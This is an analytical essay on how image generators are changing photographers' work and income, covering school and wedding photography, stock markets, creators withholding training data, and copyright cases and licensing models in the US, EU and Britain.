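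These anecdotes don't show how many sales photographers have lost. The market is large, with Lifetouch alone taking 25 million student portraits a year in the United States, according to Education Week (2026). The share of families buying school portraits was also falling long before image generators, from 69 percent in 1995 to 64 percent in 2002, as Education Week (2003) reported.

Many parents have a reason to look for alternatives. In the survey for Captura's *The School Photography Industry Report* (2026), published with a trade body for school photographers, 58 percent of 11,237 American parents called school pictures too expensive. That was about 8 percentage points more than before, but some of the rise may come from including families who hadn't recently bought school photos, whom earlier rounds left out. About 1,100 more parents answered the question about price than answered the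 one put to buyers. If all of them were non-buyers who found the pictures too expensive, the figure for buyers alone would be about 53 percent, and more than half of the increase would disappear.

A small loss of orders can greatly reduce a school photographer's profit, because the visit costs the same however many parents buy. If 320 families spend $40 each and the visit costs $9,800, the photographer takes in $12,800 and makes a profit of $3,000. Losing 19 orders, or 6 percent, reduces that profit by about a quarter. One British school photographer, Ian Gilbert, has noticed a 25 percent drop in profit, according to BriefTea's *Parents use AI to remove watermarks from school photos instead of paying*, which summarizes a BBC report. Even if AI caused the whole drop, the loss of a small minority of his customers could explain it.

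Schools still need pictures for their records and yearbooks. If parents' orders no longer cover the cost of a photographer's visit, the school may have to pay for it or take the pictures itself.

Business headshots probably resemble school portraits, although I infer this from how companies use them. Companies need website pictures in which clients can recognize the staff, preferably all in the same style. Employees in five cities can send in phone pictures, and an image generator can add matching backgrounds, so the company doesn't have to hire five photographers. Corporate communication, which includes staff portraits, was the most common main source of income in the French culture ministry's survey, so losing headshot work could affect many photographers.

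Some headshots need to be more accurate than others. An actor who looks noticeably different from the picture may annoy a casting director, and a newspaper should not run a generated portrait of a chief executive as a photograph. Photographers are therefore more likely to lose work on cheap individual headshots than on portraits for actors or the press.

### Will there be more photographers?

More people will almost certainly offer pictures, because image generators remove the need for both a camera and the skill to use one. This has already happened on the platforms researchers have studied. The number of active artists grew in the stock library study, and newcomers posted most of the AI illustrations on Pixiv.

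Another large increase in the number of photographers is much less likely. In the 2000s, people who wanted to sell pictures had to take them, which made them photographers of some kind, but people can sell generated pictures without ever taking one. Many of the new suppliers are also former buyers, such as the parents and Zalando, who aren't counted as photographers.

So far the evidence is mixed. The number of photography jobs in the US fell by about 3 percent between 2022 and 2025. But more photography businesses opened than closed in 2024, according to an industry survey described in Digital Camera World's *Want to make it as a photographer?* (2025). Both could be true if people started their own businesses after losing other work.

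### Average pay and the people at the top

Digital photography probably lowered photographers' average earnings by letting in more competitors. Image generators could also lower them by taking away routine orders, while well-known photographers keep the clients who specifically want to hire them.

Consistent with this pattern, Zalando still uses human-led production for its largest campaigns, including one in 2026 with the actress Lily Collins. The photographer Jack Davison, who has 366,000 Instagram followers, refuses jobs that would have him use AI and acknowledges that being able to do so is a privilege. PetaPixel reports that one respondent to his informal survey lost two major clients by refusing.

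Other top earners, such as the best-paid stock photographers, look more exposed. They succeeded by producing large numbers of pictures that many buyers could use, which image generators also do well. On Pixiv, the most productive illustrators cut their uploads the most, although the study didn't measure their incomes. A reputation among clients who commission work probably offers more protection than a large catalog.

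Average pay has not clearly fallen. Makridis found little evidence that AI had broadly reduced artists' earnings, and members of Britain's Association of Photographers reported higher incomes in 2026 even though many had lost work. The share who had lost commissions to AI may also have stopped rising. Videomaker's *Survey shows that 58% of photographers have lost commissioned work* (2026) puts it at 58 percent in both the 2025 and 2026 surveys. However, 1854 Photography's figures imply a lower share for 2025, so the trend is uncertain.

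Earnings from routine work are likely to fall, but there is only weak evidence so far that average earnings are falling while top earners are protected. Even a steady average could hide losses if low-paid beginners are leaving the field and dropping out of the average.

### Staff jobs and news

Newspapers had cut many of their staff photographers before image generators existed, so there are fewer jobs left to lose. Photographers who cover events still compete mainly with reporters and bystanders who have phones, because an image generator can't show what happened at last night's council meeting.

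News organizations also publish pictures that illustrate a topic rather than record an event. An article about mortgage rates might carry a photograph of a house or some keys, which an editor could replace with a generated picture. If a staff photographer spends three days a week on events and two on food, fashion and illustrations, an editor who no longer needs those two days of work may replace the photographer with a freelancer hired by the day to cover events.

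In fashion, freelancers may lose more work than in-house staff. Campaign shoots typically use crews hired for the occasion, whereas a retailer's own studio takes the product photographs that image generators still need as a starting point. The Interline expects small in-house teams of experts to supervise AI alongside creative directors. Some photographers might get those jobs, but the teams would be smaller than the crews they replaced.

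Staff jobs are more likely than not to decline further, partly because the Bureau of Labor Statistics already expects them to, for reasons that include smartphones. This decline would probably affect far fewer people than the loss of freelance commissions, since two thirds of American photographers work for themselves.

### Weddings, events and other work in person

A generated picture of a wedding wouldn't show the couple's guests on the day, and wedding photography has so far held up. Fewer wedding, event, sports and family photographers closed their businesses in 2024 than in 2023, according to the industry survey in Digital Camera World, while closures among portrait photographers rose slightly. We would expect this difference if image generators were starting to replace portraits, but a slight change in one year could have many causes. The survey may also undercount closures, because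 people who have closed their businesses are less likely to answer it.

Weddings pay relatively well too. In Zenfolio's *2024 State of the Photography Industry Report*, which drew 7,646 responses, 23 percent of full-time self-employed wedding photographers took in more than $100,000 in 2023, before expenses. Among full-time landscape photographers, 36 percent earned less than $10,000. One picture of a mountain lake can often replace another, but a couple needs pictures of their own wedding. Landscape photographers were competing with microstock and millions of skilled amateurs long before image generators, though, so AI can't explain most of the gap.

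Some photographers have found less glamorous work taking pictures that serve as records. Examples in the 2025 industry survey include pictures for insurance claims, passport photos and pictures of contractors' completed projects. A homeowner who submitted a generated picture of a damaged roof with a claim would be committing fraud.

Demand for in-person photography will probably last, but incomes from it may fall. Suppose 100 photographers share 2,000 weddings a year, or 20 each. If 25 product photographers who have lost their usual clients join them, the average falls to 16. The newcomers could take some of the smaller weddings or push prices down even if they aren't as good as the established photographers.

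Greis objects that although someone has to place a camera at the event, a machine might eventually move it, choose the moment and take the picture. A conference organizer might accept this fairly soon. But a wedding photographer also gathers relatives, calms people down and keeps out of the way during the vows, work that would be harder to automate.

### Who keeps the time that AI saves?

Most photographers now use AI themselves, mainly for tasks other than generating whole pictures. In the Zenfolio survey, the share who had never used it fell from 46 percent in 2023 to 18 percent in 2024 and 13 percent in the following year's survey. ShootProof's *The State of Photography in 2026* (2026) reports that almost half used it every week, often for office tasks such as drafting emails to clients. Digital Camera World's *Study shows 83% of photographers use AI* reports that 68 percent of professionals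 used it at least weekly, but that survey covered only 401 people, some of them hobbyists. The companies behind all these surveys sell products to photographers.

AI can give photographers back some of the time they lost when they took over retouching from film laboratories. Suppose a photographer charges $3,000 for a wedding that requires 10 hours of shooting and 30 hours of editing and office work, which comes to $75 an hour. If AI halves the 30 hours, the photographer earns $120 an hour. Once competitors have the same tools, some may cut their prices to win bookings. At $1,875, they would still earn $75 an hour, and the couple would get the whole benefit.

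Few photographers say they intend to cut prices. Aftershoot, which sells AI editing software, surveyed more than 1,000 professionals in 2025. Only 7 percent planned to use the time saved to offer more competitive prices, while 60 percent put it into client relationships and premium services, Digital Camera World reports. But 70 percent said clients seemed more sensitive to price, so photographers may have to cut prices anyway.

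Clients can benefit even if prices stay the same. In the same survey, 28 percent of photographers delivered a complete set of pictures within a week, more than twice the share a year earlier. Once couples expect this speed, it no longer brings a photographer extra bookings.

According to TechRadar, 64 percent of the photographers Aftershoot surveyed said their clients hadn't noticed any difference between AI and manual editing. That is reassuring for a busy photographer, but it also makes it hard to charge extra for careful manual editing. A beginner can buy the same software and deliver similar-looking files.

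AI editing might bring more part-time competitors into wedding photography. Someone with an office job can shoot on a Saturday but may struggle to find 30 hours for editing during the week. If AI cut that to 15 hours, the work would be more manageable. An established photographer can't use the saved time to shoot more Saturday weddings, because there are only 52 Saturdays in a year.

How photographers charge also affects how long they keep the gain from working faster. Those who bill by the hour, as an advertising photographer in Maresca's interviews began to do, pass the saving on to clients immediately, while those who charge a fixed fee keep it until competitors offer the same work for less. Photographers with more requests than free dates are best placed to keep it, because they have little reason to lower their prices.

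## Where does the comparison break down?

Digital cameras made photographers faster, but someone still had to spend time on every picture. A wedding photographer couldn't cover two weddings at once, and anyone who wanted to sell pictures of Venice had to go there. Image generators don't have these limits. This is one of several reasons to think that photographers' experience after 2000 understates the effects image generators will have, though there is a counterargument to each.

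### Output without working hours

DeviantArt, one of the largest sites where artists post their work, launched an image generator called DreamUp in November 2022. Lin (2024), in *Hiding From Generative AI*, reports that it could make three pictures a minute and cost less than 10 cents per prompt. Before the launch, digital artists who did not use AI posted an average of 1.4 works a month. AI users who joined the site in August 2023 posted about 1,500 a month in their first three months, a number DreamUp could make in a little over eight hours.

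Microstock also grew fast, but mainly by adding contributors. In 2018, Shutterstock's library held about 370 images per contributor, many of them several years old. Someone posting 1,500 pictures a month would reach that number in about a week. On DeviantArt, the number of new artists hardly changed after the launch, so a few prolific accounts supplied most of the extra pictures.

Those accounts are extreme, since newcomers on Pixiv who relied on AI averaged 15 posts a month. A picture that nobody looks at also does little harm to other artists, and the prolific newcomers on DeviantArt got fewer downloads per picture than established artists did. Lin found no clear fall in views or downloads per work for digital artists who avoided AI, but bookmarks on Pixiv fell by about 30 percent.

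Established DeviantArt artists who adopted AI posted 55 to 60 percent more, a modest increase for a tool that makes three pictures a minute. Lin points out that writing good prompts and picking the best results still take skill. Choosing also takes time, though far less than drawing each picture by hand.

### More spending, less paid work

With image generators, customers can spend more on pictures in total while people earn less from making them. Suppose spending rises 20 percent but machines supply 40 percent of its value. People supply the other 60 percent, so spending on their work is 1.2 × 0.6 = 0.72 of what it was, a fall of 28 percent. If *g* is the growth in total spending and *m* is the machines' share, which starts at zero, then:

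new spending on human work ÷ old spending = (1 + *g*) × (1 − *m*)

| Machines' share of spending | Total spending unchanged | Total up 20% | Total up 50% | Total doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −20% | −4% | +20% | +60% |
| 40% | −40% | −28% | −10% | +20% |
| 60% | −60% | −52% | −40% | −20% |

If machines take 40 percent of spending, total spending has to rise by two thirds to keep spending on human work from falling. In the most favorable case of the earlier elasticity example, cheaper photographs left the average photographer only 5 percent worse off. If machines also took 40 percent of the spending, the loss would be 43 percent.

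Nobody has measured generated pictures' share of spending, and it can differ greatly from their share of all pictures. If a photographer's picture costs $100 and a generated one costs $1, generated pictures could make up 99 of every 100 and still account for only about half the spending. A customer who replaces a $100 photograph with a $1 generated picture also reduces total spending by $99, so *g* could easily be negative.

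Human income falls less if some of the money spent on AI pictures goes to people who write prompts, select results and retouch them. If a quarter of it does, human income in the first example falls by 16 percent instead of 28. But those people may not be the ones who lost the work.

In *There are no divine rights to earn a living as a photographer*, Monti, a photographer and journalist, gives an example of someone doing without an illustrator. Monti offered the Italian edition of *MIT Technology Review* a few photographs and one ChatGPT image to go with a column, and the magazine chose the ChatGPT image. Monti thought some of the photographs were better but agreed with the editor that this one was "good enough". Price probably had little to do with the choice, since Monti supplied all the pictures.

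### Fewer places to go

Photographers who lost work in the 2000s could look for it in neighboring fields that were still growing, such as writing. Generative AI, however, affects illustration, design, video and writing at the same time.

Suppose one of five equally sized creative fields loses 10 percent of its jobs. If the displaced workers spread evenly across the other four, each of those fields must absorb only 2.5 percent more people. If all five lose 10 percent at once, a tenth of all workers must leave creative work or compete for the jobs that remain.

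Many artists already work in more than one field, but their second field is often exposed too. Respondents to the survey by Jiang and colleagues included illustrators who were also designers, animators or comic artists. Of all respondents, 80 percent believed they were competing with generative AI, and 61 percent reported disruption to their job or business. One costume designer and illustrator planned to leave for a PhD unrelated to art. The survey attracted strong opponents of AI, so these percentages are probably too high for artists in general.

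Some fields are changing faster than others, however. About a third of the respondents said their bosses or clients encouraged AI, a third said they discouraged it, and the rest reported neither. One illustrator's publishing clients strictly enforced a ban, while AI was becoming more common in advertising. A scientific illustrator said art directors would blacklist anyone they caught using it. Artists who sell in person reported that most conventions banned AI work from their sales areas. An advertising illustrator could therefore move into publishing or sell prints at conventions, but if many did, they would soon crowd those markets.

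### Faster improvement

Photographers had about 30 years to adjust to automation, from Canon's AE-1 in 1976 to touchscreen smartphones in 2007. Image generators arrived much more suddenly. Midjourney opened its test version to the public on July 12, 2022, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion on August 22, and OpenAI dropped the waiting list for DALL-E 2 on September 28.

Most studies of artists cover early image generators, and small losses from those do not guarantee small losses from later ones. Artists who gained from the early models, as some on Mihuashi seem to have, could lose from better ones. In Autor and Thompson's framework, automation can raise pay before it lowers it.

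Early studies can also overstate the effect. Some artists stopped posting because they were angry at a platform, and that anger may fade even as the models improve. Better models also don't help customers who need a record of a real event, such as a couple who want photographs of their wedding.

### Built from creators' own archives

AI developers need large numbers of existing pictures to train an image generator, whereas Canon did not need photographers' negatives to build an automatic camera. *The Law and Economics of Generative AI and Copyright* (Cooper, Martens and colleagues, 2025) describes legal uncertainty over the mass copying of protected works from the web and says that developers disclose little about where they get their data. A model trained on enough examples of an artist's work can also imitate that artist's style. An archive that once earned its owner repeat licence fees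 can therefore help train a competitor.

Creators can respond to generative AI by withholding new work, which would not have helped photographers against a camera maker. Two studies measure how many creators have done so.

#### Photographers on Unsplash

Contributors to the stock photography site Unsplash mostly let anyone use their pictures for free. In August 2020, Unsplash released data on 25,000 nature photographs that companies could use to train AI. The photographers received no payment and could opt out only by deleting their pictures.

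*Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues, 2024) compared 8,298 contributors who had at least one photograph in Unsplash's release with 3,754 who had none. The second group's photographs also met the criteria, but the database query stopped at 25,000 results. The query did not deliberately sort the photographs, so the choice among them was close to random.

The contributors whose work Unsplash released had been uploading 2.9 pictures a month. After the release, their uploads fell by 1.1 a month, or 38 percent, relative to the other group. The drop grew from about 34 percent before August 2022 to 49 percent after Stable Diffusion came out. These contributors were also three times as likely to join Unsplash+, a program that pays photographers and forbids AI training on their pictures. Few left the site altogether. By May 2023, about 4.5 percent of their accounts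 had disappeared, compared with 3.8 percent in the other group.

The 38 percent figure may be too high, because the two groups were different from the start. A contributor with many suitable photographs was more likely to have at least one in the release, and the comparison group uploaded only about one picture a month. If both groups had halved their uploads, contributors with photographs in the release would have uploaded about 1.5 fewer pictures a month and the comparison group about 0.5 fewer. The method would have produced an apparent effect of one picture a month even though the release had changed nothing.

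Peukert and colleagues report broadly similar results from a method based on percentage changes, though that method is sensitive to the heaviest uploaders. The best estimate is probably the one for contributors with exactly one photograph in the release. They had uploaded about 1.4 pictures a month, much closer to the comparison group's rate, and their uploads fell by 22 percent.

#### Artists on DeviantArt

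When DeviantArt launched DreamUp, it made all the art on the site available for AI training by default. Many artists objected, and the company reversed the default within days. Its notice, *UPDATE All Deviations Are Opted Out of AI Datasets* (2022), also offered other websites a tag for marking pictures that developers should not use.

Lin compared 4,388 digital artists with 559 craft artists, who make things such as jewelry, dolls and woodwork by hand and so had less to fear from an image generator. No artist in either group appeared to use AI. After the generator launched, digital artists posted 21 percent fewer works relative to craft artists, or roughly one fewer every three months. Other versions of the calculation put the drop at 10 to 19 percent. All of these estimates could be too low, because Lin could not observe artists who had already deleted their accounts.

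Lin also followed 1,467 artists who posted on Instagram and found no clear change there, though the estimate is imprecise enough to allow for anything from an 18 percent fall to an 8 percent rise. Peukert and colleagues followed a smaller group of Unsplash contributors on Instagram and also found no change. Most of these people therefore seem to have kept making pictures but shown fewer of them on the site that had offered their work for AI training.

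#### Does withholding matter?

Neither study measured income, and most Unsplash contributors were already giving their pictures away. According to Esade's *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on*, the release reduced the variety of new Unsplash images by around 4 percent over three years and increased repetition by 2.5 percent. For creators who want to bargain with AI developers, the main lesson is that withholding work has had a limited effect, and developers can keep using pictures that are already online.

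*Will User-Contributed AI Training Data Eat Its Own Tail?* uses an economic model to suggest that AI probably won't eliminate the supply of human work it trains on. When AI can make the easy contributions, people have more reason to make ones that take more effort. But the model assumes that people contribute because they want to create something for everyone to use, and photographers who need their work to pay the rent may stop instead.

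### Do people prefer pictures made by people?

If customers value human-made pictures for their own sake, photographers have some protection that a comparison of price and quality would miss. Some brands are betting that customers do. PYMNTS reports in *When Everything Looks Like AI, Being Real Becomes the Advantage* that Dove promised in April 2024 never to use AI to create or distort images of women in its advertising, and that LEGO gave a World Cup campaign the hashtag #HonestlyItsNotAI. It adds that none of the brands it describes has given up AI altogether.

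In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) tested how people respond to news images. They gave 2,870 British adults the same article from *The Conversation* about protests in California. Some saw a news agency's photograph and others a closely matched AI image, with or without a line saying where the picture came from. The readers could then ask for the outlet's newsletter.

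| Picture shown | Readers who thought it was AI | Readers who wanted the newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph, no credit | 47.2% | 36.5% |
| Photograph with credit | 42.9% | 39.3% |
| AI image, no label | 45.8% | 37.0% |
| AI image with label | 51.6% | 37.2% |

The differences in newsletter requests are small enough that they could be due to chance. The label also did little to inform people, since only about half of those who saw it said the picture was AI-generated.

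Readers who thought the picture was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the newsletter, even if they had seen the real photograph. The evidence is weaker for Adena and colleagues' conclusion that beliefs drive demand, because readers who already distrusted the outlet may have been more likely both to suspect the picture and to turn down the newsletter. When the economists used only the differences in belief produced by the randomly assigned labels, they could not confirm an effect on newsletter requests, but they still found that readers rated the outlet's quality lower.

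In advertising, labels seem to matter more. The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* describes a field study in which ads made entirely by AI got 19 percent more clicks than human-made ones, but labeling them as AI-generated more than erased that advantage. If both percentages apply to the same ads, a labeled AI ad would get about 18 percent fewer clicks than a human-made one (1.19 × 0.69 = 0.82).

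In *Perceptions of AI-generated profile pictures* (2026), 817 American adults rated AI headshots as higher in quality than professional photographs of the same people, but rated a picture lower when they learned that AI had made it.

Many people therefore seem to like AI pictures until they find out how the pictures were made. That gives advertisers a good reason not to tell them. A preference for human work protects photographers only if customers know which pictures are human-made, and nearly half of the British readers who saw the uncredited photograph got it wrong.

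Artists can lose out when people mistake their work for AI output. In *When online commenters 'detect' my art as AI*, Revoy (2026) collected dozens of comments that accused the artist of using AI or wondered about it, even though Revoy makes every piece by hand and shares time-lapse recordings of the process. One artist in the survey by Jiang and colleagues had started recording most of their work as proof. Making and sharing these recordings takes time that clients may not pay for.

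### Someone to answer for the picture

Clients also hire people because people can take responsibility for the work. Freelancers told Jiang and colleagues that clients who discouraged AI were concerned about copyright, confidentiality, quality and their own reputation. An illustrator can promise in a contract that a picture is original, and can fix any mistakes the client finds. One illustrator said that not using generative AI was part of the reason many clients came.

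Companies that sell image generators can provide some of this reassurance too, by promising to cover customers' legal costs, as Shutterstock did for its pictures. A client that wants a person to check every picture can give the job to an employee, who could approve far more pictures in a day than a photographer could take. The need for someone accountable is therefore a better reason to expect that some jobs will survive than that most will.

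Employees may also have less freedom than freelancers to refuse AI. One artist told Jiang and colleagues that their boss had said anyone who wanted a future in the company needed to embrace AI.

### Earlier predictions of the end

People have predicted the end of professional photography before. Arthur Rothstein said in 1981 that anybody could handle the mechanics, yet the number of American photographers still grew after 2000. One reader of Monti's essay compared today's complaints about AI to what painters must have said when people began having their portraits photographed. Portrait painters did lose sitters to photographers, though, which makes the comparison less reassuring.

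The Bureau of Labor Statistics' forecast of heavy job losses in film processing also came true, because digital cameras left lab workers with hardly any film to develop. Photographers still had scenes to photograph, and wedding photographers still do now that image generators exist. But an image generator removes the need for a real kitchen when a photographer sells pictures of sunlit kitchens, much as the digital camera removed the need for film.

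## Can copyright and licence fees protect photographers' income?

The price of stock pictures collapsed during the switch to digital, even though photographers kept their copyright. Copyright lets a photographer stop other people from copying a picture, but not from taking a similar one. Most of the new competition came from people selling their own pictures, so even perfect enforcement would have left iStockphoto's $1 pictures on sale. Some businesses did copy photographs without paying, and Luo and Mortimer found that a cheaper licence turned a few of them into customers.

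Some of the lawful competition came from free pictures. Unsplash offers about 6 million pictures from roughly 360,000 contributors, according to Peukert and colleagues, and businesses can use the vast majority of them without paying.

The most a photographer can charge for a picture depends on what else the buyer could use:

highest price = value of the picture − value of the best substitute + price of that substitute

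Suppose a picture is worth $500 to a client. The other values in the table are also invented:

| Best substitute | Value to the client | Price | Most the photographer can charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another agency's picture | $480 | $400 | $420 |
| A microstock picture | $480 | $1 | $21 |
| A generated picture | $490 | $0.10 | about $10 |
| None, because the client needs a record of one event | – | – | $500 |

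The photographer owns the same copyright in every row. A generated picture that doesn't copy any one photograph lowers the price the same way an amateur's picture did. But developers usually copy photographs to train an image generator, which gives photographers a legal claim they never had against amateurs.

### Fair use in the United States

American law allows copying without permission if it counts as fair use. Judges weigh four factors, including whether the copying serves a new purpose and whether it harms the market for the original.

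*Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) reports that the courts have not settled whether AI training qualifies as fair use. Two California judges sided with AI companies in June 2025 in cases about books, though one judge said that such copying would often be illegal. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle separate claims over pirated books. Those claims concerned how the company obtained the books, so the settlement doesn't mean that developers have to pay to train on pictures they obtained lawfully.

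In September 2026, a federal appeals court ruled against the AI company ROSS Intelligence, which had trained a rival search tool on case summaries from the legal database Westlaw. The court distinguished that tool from generative AI. Before the ruling, Jahner (2026) pointed out in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* that ROSS's product was not generative and competed with Westlaw more directly than a chatbot competes with a book.

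The next major decision will probably come from New York, where authors and newspapers are suing OpenAI and Microsoft. In September the parties asked Judge Sidney Stein to rule on fair use without a trial (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). The case concerns text, but judges in the image cases are likely to look closely at Stein's reasoning.

### What counts as harm to the market

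Photographers have the simplest copyright claim when an image generator reproduces a particular photograph closely enough to replace it. But the stock library study found that sales of human-made pictures fell by about a third, and most of the competing AI images were presumably not copies of any one photograph. To claim for that loss, photographers would need a broader definition of harm that includes competition from images that aren't copies.

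A court could count the licence fee that the developer didn't pay as market harm. The trial judge in the ROSS case accepted this argument in 2025, writing that "the effect on a potential market for AI training data is enough", according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025). The argument is partly circular, because developers have much less reason to buy licences if the law doesn't require them. It is stronger for photographs than for many other works, because stock libraries already sell pictures as training data.

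Another possibility is market dilution, the idea that a large volume of generated work harms the market for human work even if none of it is a copy. This comes closest to what the studies of picture markets measured. The US government opposes the idea, which the Justice Department called "deeply flawed" in a September 1, 2026 filing in the OpenAI case, according to a newsletter about AI litigation (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026, *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits*). The department argued that courts should judge a model's outputs separately from its training, and that a new work in the same genre does no relevant harm unless it is substantially similar to the original.

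In *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* (2026), the law professor Matthew Sag, whose own brief supports fair use, broadly agrees with the filing. But separating training from outputs is awkward for photographers, because they lose sales to generated pictures, which may not copy anything, and not to the training itself, which does involve copying.

Even if a court accepted dilution, a single photographer would find it hard to prove a loss. Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion on a dataset of more than five billion links to captioned pictures, according to Getty's complaint. If the company had left out one photographer's 1,000 pictures, the model would almost certainly have been just as good, and the photographer would have lost the same sales. The harm comes from the photographs as a group, so it is easier to show in a class action than in an individual suit.

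### Image generators in American courts

No American court has yet decided whether training an image generator on photographs is fair use. The most advanced of the artists' class actions began in January 2023 against Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt, and later added Runway. Judge William Orrick let much of it proceed in August 2024, in a ruling that IPWatchdog's *California Court Issues Mixed Order in Pivotal AI Copyright Case* (2024) describes as mixed. He has scheduled the hearing on fair use and other central questions for September 29, 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). By then, photographers will have been competing with image generators for five years. There is no trial date.

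Getty sued Stability AI in Delaware in February 2023 and moved the case to California in August 2025. It accuses the company of copying more than 12 million photographs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getty’s AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability’s Bid for Dismissal* (2026). In April 2026, Judge Trina Thompson let Getty proceed with six of its seven claims and rewrite the seventh. Stability AI had not asked her to dismiss the copyright claim, so the ruling is not evidence that Getty will win on fair use.

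Much of the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026) concerns Getty's watermark. Stable Diffusion sometimes produced pictures with a distorted version of it, and the judge thought customers might plausibly be confused about whether Getty was involved. These trademark claims protect Getty's name, so a photographer whose work Getty sells has no right to any damages unless their contract provides one.

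A newer case raises the question of whether copyright can protect a photographic style, which matters more to working photographers. EVOX Productions, which photographs cars, sued in July 2026 over about 104,000 pictures that it says developers used to train Stable Diffusion. Stability AI replied that EVOX was trying to protect a photographic "look" made up of white backgrounds, camera height and lighting, according to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026).

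Copyright generally protects a particular picture rather than the technique used to make it. Yet choosing the camera height and lighting is much of what a client pays a car photographer to do. If the court accepts Stability AI's argument, an image generator can learn those choices and apply them to another car, and the resulting image won't infringe copyright.

Stability AI also argues that EVOX sued too late. The time limit is three years, and the company says Stable Diffusion and its training data were public by October 2022. If the judge agrees, many photographers who have been waiting for the outcome of the first cases may have lost their claims over that model's original training. A hearing is due on January 11, 2027.

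### Opting out in the European Union

European photographers can refuse to let commercial developers mine their pictures, but they have to say so. The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, unless the owner has reserved that right. AI developers rely on this exception for training. For works published online, owners should reserve the right in a form that software can read.

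An opt-out is hard for photographers to use because their clients publish the pictures too. A photographer can block data mining on a portfolio site, but the hotel that commissioned the pictures may not block it on the hotel's site. Opting out also doesn't remove a photograph from a model that has already been trained, and it brings in no money unless a developer wants the pictures enough to offer a fee.

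The directive also contains an exception for scientific research, which copyright holders cannot opt out of. Robert Kneschke, the photo producer who counted Adobe Stock's AI images, sued LAION, the organization behind Stability AI's dataset, for downloading one of his photographs. A Hamburg court rejected his claim in 2024 under the German version of the research exception.

European courts may be tougher on AI outputs. An adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini chatbot gives answers that infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. That case is about news articles. If courts applied the same approach to pictures, it would help a photographer whose work a model reproduces, but not one who loses a job to an original generated picture.

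### Models trained outside Britain

Getty's British case shows how a developer can avoid one country's copyright law by training in another. Getty dropped its claim over training because it had no evidence that Stability AI had trained its model in Britain, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*. The judgment therefore did not decide whether copying pictures from the web to train AI is legal under British law, as Mondaq's *Getty Image loses copyright infringement claim against Stability AI* notes.

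Getty instead argued that the finished model was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had imported into the UK. British law forbids importing or dealing in a copy that one knows or has reason to believe is infringing. The High Court rejected Getty's argument in November 2025 because the model did not store its photographs.

A judge then allowed Getty to appeal, saying that the question had "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models (Tobitt, 2025, *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is ‘damp squib’*). Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026 (Pinsent Masons, *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*). If Getty wins, developers could be liable in Britain for models they trained anywhere.

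### Would a training fee make photographers more competitive?

If photographers won all these cases and every developer had to buy a licence, photographers would receive some money, but generated images would remain almost as cheap. If a developer pays $200 million for training pictures and its customers generate 10 billion images, the fee adds two cents to the cost of each image. For a shop choosing between a $100 photograph and a 10-cent generated picture, the generated picture would now cost 12 cents.

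A royalty on every generated picture would work differently, because the developer would owe more each time someone used the model. At $1 a picture, it might discourage people from generating hundreds of images to upload to a stock library, but it would hardly affect the shop's decision. It would also be difficult to collect from people who run a model such as Stable Diffusion on their own computers.

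If some photographers refused to license their work, developers could also use free collections such as Unsplash or buy access to a stock library. Adobe says it trained the first version of its image generator, Firefly, on Adobe Stock pictures, openly licensed work and pictures whose copyright had expired. Briefing.com blamed Firefly, among other products, for the decline in Adobe's stock sales. A model that raises fewer copyright objections can therefore take just as much work from photographers, and may take more if companies that were worried about lawsuits feel safe using it.

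### How much training data earns

Shutterstock's contributors could have earned at most about $65 million from training data in 2022, based on the company's annual report. Its revenue that year was $828 million, of which about $763 million came from downloads, estimated by multiplying their number by their average price. The remaining $65 million included all sales of training data as well as custom work.

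Stock photography businesses usually pay the photographer 15 to 40 percent of a licence fee, according to Newton and Dhole's *Is AI Art Another Industrial Revolution in the Making?* (2023). If Shutterstock had passed on the same share of the whole $65 million, contributors would have received 1.6 to 4.4 cents for each of the 600 million images in its library, or an average of $4 to $11 for each of the 2.3 million approved contributors. By comparison, ordinary downloads earned contributors an average of 69 cents per image in 2018.

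A few contributors may have received more than these averages, since a developer may buy only part of the library. Sales of training data have also probably grown a great deal since 2022. But even if Shutterstock paid contributors 40 percent of those sales, it would need to sell $415 million of data a year to match the $166 million in royalties they earned in 2018.

How a library divides the money affects what photographers do next. Shutterstock's Contributor Fund, announced in 2022 when the company extended its partnership with OpenAI, pays contributors according to how much of their work is in the datasets Shutterstock sells. This rewards people with large collections, even if customers never bought many of the pictures. Adobe based its first Firefly bonus, in 2023, on how many images a contributor had on sale and how often customers had recently licensed them. This favors pictures people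 want, but photographers who lost sales to Firefly would also get a smaller bonus.

Neither method gives photographers much reason to plan a new shoot. At 4.4 cents per image, 50 new pictures would bring in $2.20 a year.

### Individual licences, collective licences and levies

Photographers could be paid for the use of their work in AI training in three main ways. They or their agencies could negotiate with developers, a collecting society could negotiate for all its members, or a government could charge developers a levy and distribute the proceeds.

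| | Who gets paid | Basis for payment | Incentive to make new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual licence | Owners of large or unusual archives, and libraries that pass on a share | A negotiated price | Strong for pictures that developers lack, weak for common subjects |
| Collective licence | Members of the society and, in some countries, non-members | A standard fee, divided by the society's rules | Depends on whether new work increases a member's share |
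| Levy | Anyone the law makes eligible | A charge on AI companies or their sales | Weak if everyone gets the same amount |

Individual licences suit EVOX better than they suit a wedding photographer. A developer that wants accurate pictures of every car model may have few other sources, but no developer needs pictures of a particular couple's wedding. Even Getty's 12 million photographs amount to only about 0.2 percent of the five billion links in Stability AI's dataset, though they are probably more useful than the average picture on the web.

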